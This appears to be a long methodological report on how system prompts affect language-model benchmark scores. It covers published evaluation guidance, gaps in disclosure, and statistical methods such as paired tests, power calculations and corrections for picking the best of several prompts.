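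Suppose two equally good prompts give different results on 10% of 200 questions. The difference between their scores has a standard error of √(0.10/200), or about 2.2 points, so a gap of one or two points could easily be due to chance. Among 20 good prompts, one will usually look like the best by luck.

Du and colleagues propose choosing a prompt by its average score minus a penalty for variation between samples:

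selection score = average score − z × (standard deviation / √K)

K is the number of samples, and z sets the size of the penalty, which was 1 in the tests. Each prompt was chosen on four samples and tested on the fifth. For Qwen2.5-7B on samples of 50 GSM8K questions, the penalty raised accuracy from 22.8% to 31.2%. On samples of 100, it lowered accuracy from 29.4% to 27.4%, and the results on MMLU were also mixed. The standard deviation of only five samples is a poor estimate, so it is not surprising that the method sometimes picks the wrong prompt.

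The result weakens any claim to have found the best system prompt by trying many on a small test. It supports rejecting a bad prompt more strongly than it supports choosing between good ones.

### Why the conclusions differ

*Flaw or Artifact?* and *Brittlebench* appear to contradict each other, but their data on individual answers are surprisingly close. Hua and colleagues measured how consistently a question came out right or wrong across the 12 templates with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of marks. For right-or-wrong results, it converts directly into the brittleness score:

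within-question share = (1 − kappa) × (n − 1)/n

Here n is the number of prompts. In the example with four questions and three prompts, kappa is 1/3, and the formula gives (2/3) × (2/3), or 44%, the same as before.

Even with students marking the answers and only the template changing, the formula puts 19% of the variance within questions for GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, 21% for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge and 30% for Gemma-2 on GPQA. Hua and colleagues call this level of agreement high. Romanou and colleagues, who report more than 25% for the commercial models and about half for most of the open-weight ones, treat similar figures as a serious problem.

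Hua and colleagues and *Brittlebench* disagree mostly about whether average scores move, which depends heavily on the kind of change. Hua and colleagues reworded instructions and altered the answer format but left the question intact. Paraphrasing, the nearest equivalent in *Brittlebench*, was also fairly harmless, except for GPT-5, which was the exception for almost every change. The worst paraphrase lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and the Qwen3 models' scores by between 0.5 and 1.2, while both Llama-3.1 models scored higher with every paraphrase. The large average losses came from heavy typos and padding, which Hua and colleagues did not test.

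Scoring explains another part of the gap. The most extreme results, including Gemma-2's fall to 25% on ARC-Challenge and Llama-3.1-8B's scores below chance, tend to come from set-ups that compare option probabilities or require an answer in an exact place. But scoring can't explain everything. Claude still lost 4.3 points to typos in the questions, and it is hard to see why those would make its answers harder to extract.

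*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) tested chat models on 200 multiple-choice MMLU questions about computer science. Accuracy changed when all the correct answers were moved to the same letter, and also when the prompt was rewritten in a casual, formal or more detailed style. Accuracy was generally lower with longer prompts, though 200 questions are too few to measure small differences. The paper's alternative test has no answer options. It gives the model the beginning of a sentence from a research paper and scores how highly the model ranks the technical term that comes next. This avoids the problem of answer format, but it measures how well a model continues a text, which differs considerably from answering a question under a system prompt.

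The studies' disagreement about role prompts is fairly narrow. Where answer extraction seems to have worked, as with Claude and Qwen3, adding a persona moved the average score by a point or less. The main evidence for a large effect is the 15-point loss in Llama-3.1-8B, but that model's scores also look the most affected by missing answers. Marking its saved replies by hand or with a judge model would show how much of the loss was real.

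## What official guidance asks evaluators to fix and report

In 2026 two official bodies published advice on what evaluators should keep and disclose. Other people need the model's saved replies to re-score them, and a record of each evaluator's prompt to tell whether two scores came from the same one. Neither document is binding, and both cover model testing in general, so readers mostly have to work out how the advice applies to system prompts.

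The first document is a draft, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released it in January 2026. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, and tests advanced models with American AI companies. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March. The draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

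The second, from July 2026, is *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes the European Union and nine countries, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. It wrote the document for third-party evaluators, who test models they didn't build.

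The two documents agree on a lot, but their agreement isn't independent support for their advice, because the Network built its document on the NIST draft and refers readers to that draft throughout. CAISI also hosted the Network's December 2025 meeting on automated evaluation, and NIST (2026) describes the consensus there as reflecting much of CAISI's own work.

AI 800-2 was still a draft when the Network cited it. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on a separate draft numbered SP 2400-801, so a final version of AI 800-2 may have a different number.

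### Recording the prompt and publishing it

The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs. It also asks them to record the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and all relevant settings, including prompt templates and scoring rules. These records would include the system prompt, although the Network doesn't single it out. Its advice is mostly about keeping records, and it doesn't list what evaluators must publish.

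Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes from the draft's separate practice on sharing evaluation details and data. NIST suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each question as well as the average, and it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a precondition for checking the safety of agents. Transcripts would be just as useful for knowledge tests, because they let readers tell wrong answers from refusals and extraction failures.

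A log of the messages sent can still leave out part of the prompt, such as a default that the chat template adds or text that a company inserts on its own servers.

The most specific recommendation comes from outside government. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, recommends an "evaluation pipeline card" for every scored task. The card would give the exact task prompt, the system prompt, any worked examples, the policy on chat formatting and the instructions on answer format. It would also include the answer-extraction program or, if a model grades the answers, that model's prompt and settings. The audit recommends one card per task because tasks within the same benchmark can use different prompts, extraction rules and policies on which questions count towards the total.

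In *Scientific Agents*, counting failed calls as wrong answers changed a difference of less than one point to 17.6 points. A reader would have needed to know how failed calls were scored, as well as the system prompt, to interpret the score.

### Prompts that differ between models

The Network separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator marks them. Marking should always be the same for every model. Whether the prompts should also be the same depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do may adapt the prompt to it, because performance on a poorly suited prompt is weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one.

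In this part of the document, the Network writes that prompts and settings should stay constant when the goal is to test whether a particular prompt works better for a particular model. This is confusing because an evaluator can't test that without changing the prompt. The sensible reading is that everything else should stay constant.

The two legitimate ways to compare models can produce different winners. In the separator experiment by Su and colleagues, for example, Llama-3.1-8B could beat the other two small models only when the separators differed. A table that reports one model with a tuned prompt and another with a stock prompt mixes the two approaches, so it is not a valid comparison of either kind.

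Marking every model's replies the same way doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because one extraction rule can work for some models' replies and fail on others'. Reading transcripts for formatting errors and subtle refusals, as the Network advises, is the better safeguard.

Both documents also call for external validity, meaning that test conditions should resemble real use. This can make scores harder to compare. For example, a hospital choosing a model for its chatbot should test it with the chatbot's long system prompt, even though nobody else's published scores will have come from that prompt.

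### How much prompt testing to do

The Network sets no minimum number of prompts. Evaluators may revise prompts by hand or with the help of a language model, but they must record what they changed, why, and how the results changed. They must also revise prompts using questions that don't count towards the final score. The Network calls failure to separate these from the scored questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

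As a starting point, it suggests dividing the questions into three sets:

- two to five questions for trying things out and reading the replies
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning the prompt and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is finished

The rule is sound, but the percentages work badly for small tests. GPQA-Diamond, the most widely used part of GPQA, has 198 questions, which would leave 40 to 59 for the final score. For a model that gets about 77% right, the 95% margin of error would be 11 to 13 points, too wide to detect the effect of a one-sentence role. The same split of MMLU's 14,042 questions would leave at least 2,800, with a margin of less than two points. According to a footnote in the document, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more.

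The tuning set for GPQA-Diamond would also be small, at 139 to 158 questions. Du and colleagues found that none of 20 prompts was consistently best, even with 200 questions, so tuning on this scale can rule out bad prompts but can't reliably rank the good ones.

The Network also tells evaluators to use the exploratory questions, the smallest set, to check that their results roughly match the developer's published score. The check is meant to catch faults such as a wrongly configured chat template. Five questions are too few for this, because the score can only move in steps of 20 points. Evaluators also need the developer's prompt, because a different prompt could cause a mismatch even without a fault.

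### Registering the plan before the test

Records of prompt tuning are only useful if they are complete. If an evaluator tries twenty system prompts and reports only the best one, readers won't know about the other nineteen, even if the report includes the best prompt in full.

Pre-registration is meant to prevent this. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol in which evaluators set their goals, design the test, and write and register a plan before they run anything. They can still change the plan afterwards, but they must document and justify each change. The idea comes mainly from medicine, where most countries require researchers to register the methods and analysis plans of clinical trials because drug developers had an incentive to bury unfavourable results. Carro and colleagues argue that AI developers have a similar incentive, and could choose benchmarks, comparisons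 or measures that make their systems look good.

A useful plan for a study of system prompts would name the baseline, list the exact prompts, and state which difference is the main result. If Basil and colleagues had registered the young-child role in *Playing Pretend* as their main hypothesis, the role's gain on GPQA would deserve more weight than it does as one of many comparisons.

Carro and colleagues also criticise reporting forms that evaluators fill in only after the test. Such forms can make a questionable procedure look respectable, because they describe what the evaluators did but not what they had planned. The Network's glossary calls pre-registration best practice, and describes a demanding version in which evaluators review and approve even a draft of the results report before they start work on the model.

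Registration makes selective reporting easier to detect, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen prompts are good, and an evaluator could test prompts privately first and register the one that did best. Registration helps most when the plan also commits the evaluator to questions that nobody has yet used for tuning.

### Variation between prompts

NIST's draft discusses prompt sensitivity and recommends documenting test settings. According to the passage the Princeton researchers quote, the statistical analysis behind error bars may not account for factors such as prompt format, even though these can shift the results at random or in one direction.

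The draft names the same two sources of variation as Wang, between runs and between questions. NIST's companion report, AI 800-3, sets out statistical models for measuring this uncertainty. An interval built from those two sources applies only to the prompt that was tested. If a model scores 70% with a margin of two points, it could still score below 68% or above 72% with a different system prompt.

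The Princeton researchers think the draft understates the problem. They recommend running every task several times, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning, and publishing how much the results vary. They base this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task. Agents often handled real technical faults, such as a service timing out, but failed when someone reworded a request.

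That finding concerns agents, which can go wrong at any of many steps, so it doesn't transfer directly to a test in which the model answers one question. It still supports the researchers' wider point that repeated runs and reworded prompts measure different things. An agent that gives the same result five times under one wording may still fail under another.

The Network asks for several trials per question and for standard errors or confidence intervals. The record of prompt changes would also give some idea of prompt sensitivity, but it would be biased because evaluators revise prompts to improve the score. It would show the gains from fixing bad prompts rather than the variation in scores among reasonable ones.

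### What published results leave out

Current practice falls short of even the basic advice. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked which settings were reported with them. Counting each combination of model, benchmark and specific measure once gave 50,461 combinations, of which 96.5% lacked at least one setting from a minimal list.

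For ordinary question-and-answer tests, that minimal list contains only the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of the reply. The temperature was missing in 93.9% of cases and the maximum length in 95.6%.

The list does not include the system prompt, so a result reported with a temperature and a maximum length would pass even if nobody knew what prompt the evaluator had used. The 96.5% therefore does not measure how often evaluators leave out the system prompt, and the 3.5% that passed may not be repeatable. The site's version for general readers adds to the confusion by describing a failed check as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Under the published definition, that statement could appear beside a result whose evaluator had disclosed the prompt but not the temperature.

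Some of the missing settings may have been reported elsewhere. The collection draws on leaderboards, files from common test programs and contributions from volunteers, so it could easily lack a setting that an evaluator reported only in a paper's appendix. Readers of the leaderboard still wouldn't see that setting.

Developers disclosed fewer basic settings than independent evaluators did. Both had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the independent reports contained 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' reports contained none. Developers also publish documents called system cards with new models. Carro and colleagues found that recent cards from some of the largest developers gave very little information about why the developer had chosen particular benchmarks, or whether it had run others without reporting them.

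Independent checks are also rare. 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In a small group of 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, 94 showed a gap above 5%, the threshold Reuel and colleagues use to flag a disagreement.

The threshold is the same for every benchmark and doesn't account for random variation, so it is poorly suited to detecting the effects of prompts. On GPQA-Diamond, two scores near 77% would have to differ by about eight points to be significant if they came from independent samples, so the site can flag a gap that isn't significant. On the full MMLU, a gap of just over one point would be significant, but the site would not flag it. Most of the credible effects of ordinary roles are smaller than 5%, so the site would miss them.

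Pre-registration hardly appears in the collection, and the field for a link to a registered plan was empty for every benchmark. Reuel and colleagues created that field themselves, so the blanks mostly show that nobody had filled it in yet.

### Four ways to run the same test

Public test code often reveals more than the published score does. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, from a research group that runs its own tests of new models, compares how four widely used programs run GPQA-Diamond:

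| Program | System message | Request for step-by-step reasoning | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | None | Yes | 0.0 for models reached through an API |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Depends on the model | Yes | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | None | No | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | "You are a helpful assistant." | No | 0.5 |

In simple-evals, the older OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 get the assistant prompt. Models based on ChatGPT get a different system message, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet get a long one, and reasoning models get none. A comparison of GPT-4.1 with a reasoning model in simple-evals is therefore also a comparison between a model that gets the assistant prompt and one that gets no system message.

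"None" in the table describes what the program sends. The gpt-oss models may still read the system message that their own format supplies.

Epoch AI tested gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That gap of about 12 questions was not statistically significant, and runs of a single set-up varied by about as much. Epoch AI concludes that the prompt usually matters little for modern reasoning models on simple tests like this one, which fits the small effects in most of the controlled experiments. But the test was too small to rule out an effect of a few percentage points, and because the temperature also varied, it doesn't isolate the effect of the system message.

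The company hosting a model often affected scores more than the prompt did. Some providers cut replies short or returned errors, and Amazon's service never received the reasoning level that Epoch AI had requested through OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same there at all three levels. Because the aim here was to compare providers, Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. For the scores on its public Benchmarking Hub, it keeps retrying until almost no errors remain. Each policy suits its purpose, but the two can give different scores for the same model and prompt, so a reader needs to know which one applied.

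### Repeating a score and comparing it

Full disclosure makes a test repeatable. It doesn't make two scores comparable, and Reuel and colleagues treat these as separate properties.

Suppose one laboratory tests model X with the assistant prompt and reports 70%. Another tests model Y on the same questions with an expert prompt and reports 72%. Both publish everything, so anyone can repeat either test. The gap between the scores still has two parts:

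Y with expert prompt − X with assistant prompt = (Y − X, both with assistant prompt) + (expert − assistant prompt, both for Y)

Nobody has run model Y with the assistant prompt, so the published figures can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt. If Y would score 69% with that prompt, it is one point worse than X under the same prompt, and the expert prompt raised its score by three points. If Y would score 73%, it is three points better than X, and the expert prompt lowered its score by one point.

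Conversely, a company that tests ten models with the same secret system prompt can compare them with one another, but nobody outside the company can repeat the test or find out whether the prompt happened to suit one of them. Disclosure is still useful in the first example because it lets a third party identify the missing test and run it.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) suggests improving leaderboards by placing results with nominally identical set-ups next to each other. This requires no new tests, only that people who submit scores also submit their settings. According to the paper, however, a study can disclose everything and still use the wrong baseline. Disclosure also cannot solve the problem of a commercial model that changes while its name stays the same. Even the original evaluator, using the same prompt and code, may then be unable to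 repeat the score.

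## How to design and analyse a comparable evaluation

An evaluator has to decide what a score should mean before choosing a system prompt. A score of 75% on medical questions could describe a model with its default settings, inside a particular product, or with the best prompt anyone could reasonably write for it.

| What the score should mean | System prompt to use | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
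| Performance with default settings | None sent, so the model reads whatever its template or maker supplies | People who use the model as it comes |
| Performance in a stated product | The product's own prompt, word for word, with the same tools and settings | People who run or buy that product |
| Performance with the best reasonable prompt | A prompt tuned for each model, within a fixed budget | Developers who will tune a prompt anyway |

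A model's default system prompt is not always empty. Qwen2.5's template inserts an assistant prompt when the evaluator sends no system prompt. A test of default performance should keep that inserted prompt, but a test of the prompt's effect has to remove it.

*State of What Art?* (2024) draws a similar distinction. It recommends averaging scores over many prompts to measure how robust a model is, and comparing models under their own best prompts when choosing one to build on. The paper implies that the average score and the best-prompt score are not interchangeable.

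### One prompt for every model or a tuned prompt for each

People who favour tuning argue that an evaluation with a shared prompt partly measures how well the prompt's wording suits each model. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, add that companies tune their prompts before deployment, so a ranking under an untuned prompt can lead them to choose the wrong model. They tuned prompts for five models on eight tasks, and Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings before and after tuning averaged only 0.23. On MMLU it was 0.40, which means, with five models and no ties, that seven of the ten pairs of models kept their order and three reversed.

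Some of that reshuffling is probably noise. Sadjoli and colleagues ran the tuning once per model and did not measure how much the results would vary between runs. After tuning, a model with 8 billion parameters had the top score on the mathematics set GSM8K, ahead of three commercial models and an open model with 123 billion parameters. Answer format or closely bunched scores may explain that ranking better than mathematical ability does.

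*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared five prompting methods on six models and seven tests. Using each model's best method raised accuracy by about six points on average and changed the ranking on five of the seven tests. On MMLU-Pro, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% when each model used its best method. With 1,000 questions, either gap could be due to chance.

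The averages also weaken the case for tuning the prompt separately for each model. Average accuracy was 60.5% with the standard prompt, 61.4% with a more structured one, 66.2% after adding a request for step-by-step reasoning, and 66.3% with automatically tuned prompts. Most of the gain came from the request for step-by-step reasoning, which an evaluator could give to every model.

The main reason to give every model the same prompt is that developers who choose their own can pick prompts that raise their model's rank. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) examines a leaderboard that lets contributors set the prompt. The leaderboard ranks embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. When one developer used the best of about 40 prompts for each task and everyone else kept the default, its model rose from fifth place to third out of six.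 The last-placed model could reach first, but only if its rivals used their worst prompts. Embedding models don't answer questions, so the effects may differ in size for language models, but developers have the same incentive to choose favourable prompts.

A fair comparison of models with tuned prompts needs one party to tune the prompt for every model with the same effort. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines effort as a budget of tokens, from 500,000 to 6.5 million, and gives every model the same budgets. The effort still isn't perfectly equal, because a model that writes long answers uses more tokens on each candidate prompt, so fewer can be tested. Reporting the number of candidate prompts and tuning questions alongside the tokens would reveal this difference. In the paper, a tuned score means what a given model would score on new questions after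 a given tuning method had used a given budget.

The tuning questions must also stay separate from the scored ones, as the International Network advises. This matters more as the tuning budget grows, because the tuner gets more chances to find a prompt that suits only the test questions.

One way to equalise effort across models is to give each the same short training procedure. *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan) describes training ten lists of numbers that are placed before the question instead of written instructions. Every model gets 80 training steps on separate questions. The share of answers in the right format rose to 90–100%, while a separate measure of knowledge stayed flat. The method needs access to the model's internals, and because it replaces the written prompt, it can't measure the effect of an instruction such as "You are a physician".

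For claims about knowledge, a shared prompt is a better starting point than a prompt tuned for each model. It takes less work, gives developers less room to choose a prompt that favours their own model, and should cause little distortion if it gives a clear answer format and allows reasoning. It is not neutral, though, so evaluators should repeat the comparison with one or two other reasonable wordings. Tuning makes more sense when the evaluation is for a buyer who will tune the prompt anyway.

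### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator should first fix the user message, including the question, the option labels and the instruction on how to answer. To study both role and format, the evaluator can test every role with every format. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests all 27 combinations of format, persona and urgency on the same 164 programming problems.

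Any study of a role should include both an empty system prompt and the assistant prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", so that readers can tell whether an expert prompt beats having no instructions or only beats the assistant prompt. A long prompt also needs a control of similar length and layout but unrelated content, as in *Scientific Agents*.

Running one prompt twice under two different labels is also a useful check, because the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test, comparing two samples from the same model. If the analysis repeatedly shows effects in such a test, the procedure is flawed.

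The evaluator should then freeze the plan. Before the main runs of *Scientific Agents*, Kassis fixed the questions, the matching of profiles to questions and the planned comparisons, and he later listed every departure from the plan. In one case, the provider rejected the high reasoning setting, so Kassis requested the minimal one, and usage records showed that the model was still reasoning. Without those records, he might have wrongly reported that the model was tested with its reasoning switched off.

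The run order should be random. If the evaluator runs the whole test with the empty prompt on Monday and with the assistant prompt on Tuesday, any change at the provider overnight will look like an effect of the prompt. Shuffling all the question-prompt pairs and running each in a new conversation spreads such changes over both conditions.

Repeated runs show how much the result varies when the setup stays the same. Kassis ran part of SuperGPQA three times, and the matched profile scored 1.8, 0 and 0.4 points higher than the assistant prompt. The first few repeats help most. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of a model's score by a third. Answering four times cuts it by half, and six times by five ninths, but further repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds in total.

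Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute, because it makes runs agree by changing what they measure. Suppose a model answers a set of true-or-false questions, and its chance of being correct is spread evenly across them from one third to 100%. If it samples its answers, it scores about 67% on average. If it always gives its more probable answer, it gets only the questions where that chance is above 50% right, and scores 75% on every run.

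Some calls to the model will fail. The evaluator should retry them under the same rule for every prompt, never rerun a question because the answer was wrong, and compare the prompts on the questions that received a response under all of them. The report should give the number of failures under each prompt before and after the retries.

Every response then needs a category: correct, wrong, refused, cut off or unreadable. Refusals and unreadable answers can count as wrong in the main score, since the user got no usable answer, but the separate counts help explain why a score changed.

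### A worked example with 1,000 questions

The following numbers are invented. An evaluator gives one model 1,000 questions, once with an empty system prompt and once with the assistant prompt.

| | Assistant prompt right | Assistant prompt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt right | 702 | 50 | 752 |
| Empty prompt wrong | 38 | 210 | 248 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

The model scores 75.2% with the empty prompt and 74.0% with the assistant prompt. To find out how certain the difference is, give each question a value d: −1 if only the empty prompt got it right, +1 if only the assistant prompt did, and 0 if the result was the same. Then:

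average d = (38 − 50)/1,000 = −0.012, or −1.2 points

variance of d = (38 + 50)/1,000 − (−0.012)² = 0.0879

standard error = √(0.0879/1,000) = 0.0094, or 0.94 points

95% interval = −1.2 ± 1.96 × 0.94, or about −3.0 to +0.6 points

The standard error is how much the measured difference would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the test with another 1,000 questions of the same kind. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect, but also with a three-point loss.

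An evaluator who has only the two percentages must treat them as if they came from different questions:

unpaired standard error = √[(0.752 × 0.248 + 0.740 × 0.260)/1,000] = 0.0195, or 1.95 points

That is about twice as large, and the interval widens to between −5.0 and +2.6. The unpaired formula allows for the chance that one prompt got easier questions. Both prompts had the same questions here, so that source of error cancels out.

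McNemar's test treats the 88 disagreements as coin tosses and asks whether a split of 50 to 38 is surprising. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* gives the usual formula, with b and c as the two counts:

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 12²/88 = 1.64

This gives a p-value of about 0.20, or 0.24 with the exact version of the test. The split would have to be at least 54 to 34 to be significant at the usual 0.05 level on the exact test.

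The choice between the two versions of the test can decide whether a result near the threshold counts as significant, so the plan should specify which one will be used. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), the gap between two models had a p-value of 0.049 by the formula and 0.054 by the exact test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for such comparisons, uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

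A non-significant result doesn't show that the prompts are equivalent. To claim equivalence, the evaluator must decide in advance what size of difference is too small to matter. If the limit is one point in either direction, the standard procedure requires the entire 90% interval to fall between −1 and +1. Here the interval runs from −2.7 to +0.3, so the test has shown neither harm nor equivalence.

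The response categories could change the explanation for the 1.2-point drop. Suppose 14 of the 50 questions that the model lost with the assistant prompt had unreadable replies under that prompt, and two of the 38 it gained had unreadable replies under the empty prompt. Without those 16 questions, the model would have lost 36 and gained 36, so the whole drop would come from replies that the scoring program couldn't read.

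### How many questions a one-point effect needs

Many of the credible effects of ordinary system prompts are about a point or less, and 1,000 questions are too few to detect them reliably. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that the test would find a real effect of the chosen size four times out of five. The required number of questions is:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of d / effect²

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the prompts still disagree on 8.8% of questions and the true effect is one point, the variance is 0.088 − 0.01² = 0.0879, and:

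N = 7.85 × 0.0879/0.01² ≈ 6,900

An unpaired comparison would need almost 30,000 questions for each prompt. At the same rate of disagreement, a paired comparison can reliably detect effects down to about six points on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, and about 0.7 points on MMLU, which has 14,042.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on how often the two conditions disagree. In Poonia and Jain's experiment, changing the assistant prompt to a student role changed whether the answer was right on 3.5% of questions. At that rate, about 2,700 questions would be enough to detect a one-point gap in accuracy. Comparing different models requires more questions because they disagree more often. Wang found that the variance of the paired difference between two models is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of them. For models near 75% accuracy, detecting a one-point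 gap would take almost 15,000 questions.

Sample-size calculators are easy to misuse here. Kotawala tried five tools and formulas on a comparison of 65% with 60% that needed 1,028 paired questions. Three give the size of each group for an unpaired test, and applying the common correction for pairing to that figure gives 515, about half the number needed. Counting disagreements in a small pilot and then using the formula above avoids this problem.

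Running each prompt several times can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose a second run with the empty prompt disagrees with the first on 70 of the 1,000 questions. Variation between runs would then account for about 0.070 of the 0.088 variance between the two prompts. With five runs per prompt, that part would shrink to 0.014, and detecting a one-point effect would take about 2,500 questions. But the evaluator must make 12,500 calls per prompt instead of 6,900, so repeats are most useful when good questions are scarce.

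These formulas also assume that the questions are independent. A model's answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, so these questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On one reading test, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. Answers to questions on the same subject can also be related. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that the test was too small to reliably separate four of the nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks. That rose to six pairs when the analysis grouped questions by subject.

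### Picking the best of several prompts

Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good system prompts, and each score has independent random noise with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest score will be 1.54 points above the prompt's true score. With five prompts the excess is about 1.2 points, and with 20 it is about 1.9.

When all the prompts are tested on the same questions, only part of the noise in their scores is independent, because an easy set of questions raises every score without favouring any one prompt. In the worked example, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of 0.94 points, so each score has independent noise of 0.94/√2, or 0.66 points. The best of ten equally good prompts would then score about one point too high, which is still as large as most of the effects at issue.

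Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. The top prompt scored an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method.

Luck explains only part of that gap. The reference is a weighted average over the shortlisted prompts, and the weights are nearly equal. For example, a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 35%. If the winning prompt really is better than the others, its advantage also adds to the gap. The figures are therefore a rough upper limit on the exaggeration.

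The simplest remedy is to score the chosen prompt on fresh questions. If there are none, a statistical correction can help. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, developed one for leaderboards of models, and the same reasoning applies to prompts:

1. Draw a random sample of the test questions, smaller than the full test, allowing repeats.
2. Find the winner on that sample, and subtract its score on the full test from its score on the sample.
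3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
4. Scale the average down to allow for the smaller samples, and subtract it from the published top score.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the two leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues also chose winners on half of the questions in each of 14 tests and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points, but testing the winner on fresh questions is still better.

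An evaluator who reports all ten comparisons with the baseline needs a stricter significance threshold. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Chandrahas applied it to published MMLU scores for nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant. Results for individual questions weren't public, so the analysis had to be unpaired, and a paired one might have found more significant gaps. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrects its main tests for multiple comparisons and labels the rest as exploratory, which is a sensible way to include side questions without overstating the answers.

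### When mixed models help

A paired comparison works well for two prompts and one model. With several models, several prompts and repeated runs, the number of pairs grows quickly, but a mixed-effects model can analyse all the answers together. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) recommends this approach.

Accuracy can mean two things. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. The paired standard error of 0.94 points in the worked example is for generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without good evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy.

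A mixed model for a study of system prompts might look like this:

log[P/(1 − P)] = model + prompt + (model × prompt) + question

P is the probability of a correct answer. The left side is the log-odds, which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit, so the equation can't predict an accuracy above 100%. The question term accounts for each question's difficulty, which the analysis treats as a random draw from a bell curve, much as Zheng and colleagues' regression treated the offsets of different models.

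Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, shows that on GPQA-Diamond the mixed-effects model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. The mixed-effects model can also use incomplete data, estimate each question's difficulty, and separate variation between questions from variation between runs.

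The extra precision depends on the assumptions in the equation above, including that a prompt shifts the log-odds equally on every question. If an expert prompt helps with medicine and hurts with law, that assumption is false, and the interval for the prompt's effect may be too narrow. The evaluator can let the effect vary by subject or question, but estimating that variation takes more data. For one model, two prompts and no missing answers, the paired calculation is simpler and usually sufficient.

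### Testing whether a prompt affects two models differently

It is tempting to test a prompt on each model separately and compare the verdicts. Take another invented case, in which the assistant prompt lowers model A's score by 2.0 points and model B's by 1.0, each with a standard error of 0.94. The loss is significant for A (p = 0.03) but not for B (p = 0.29). It would be wrong to conclude that the prompt harms A more than B. The test has to be on the difference between the two effects:

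difference = (assistant − empty, for A) − (assistant − empty, for B) = −2.0 − (−1.0) = −1.0 points

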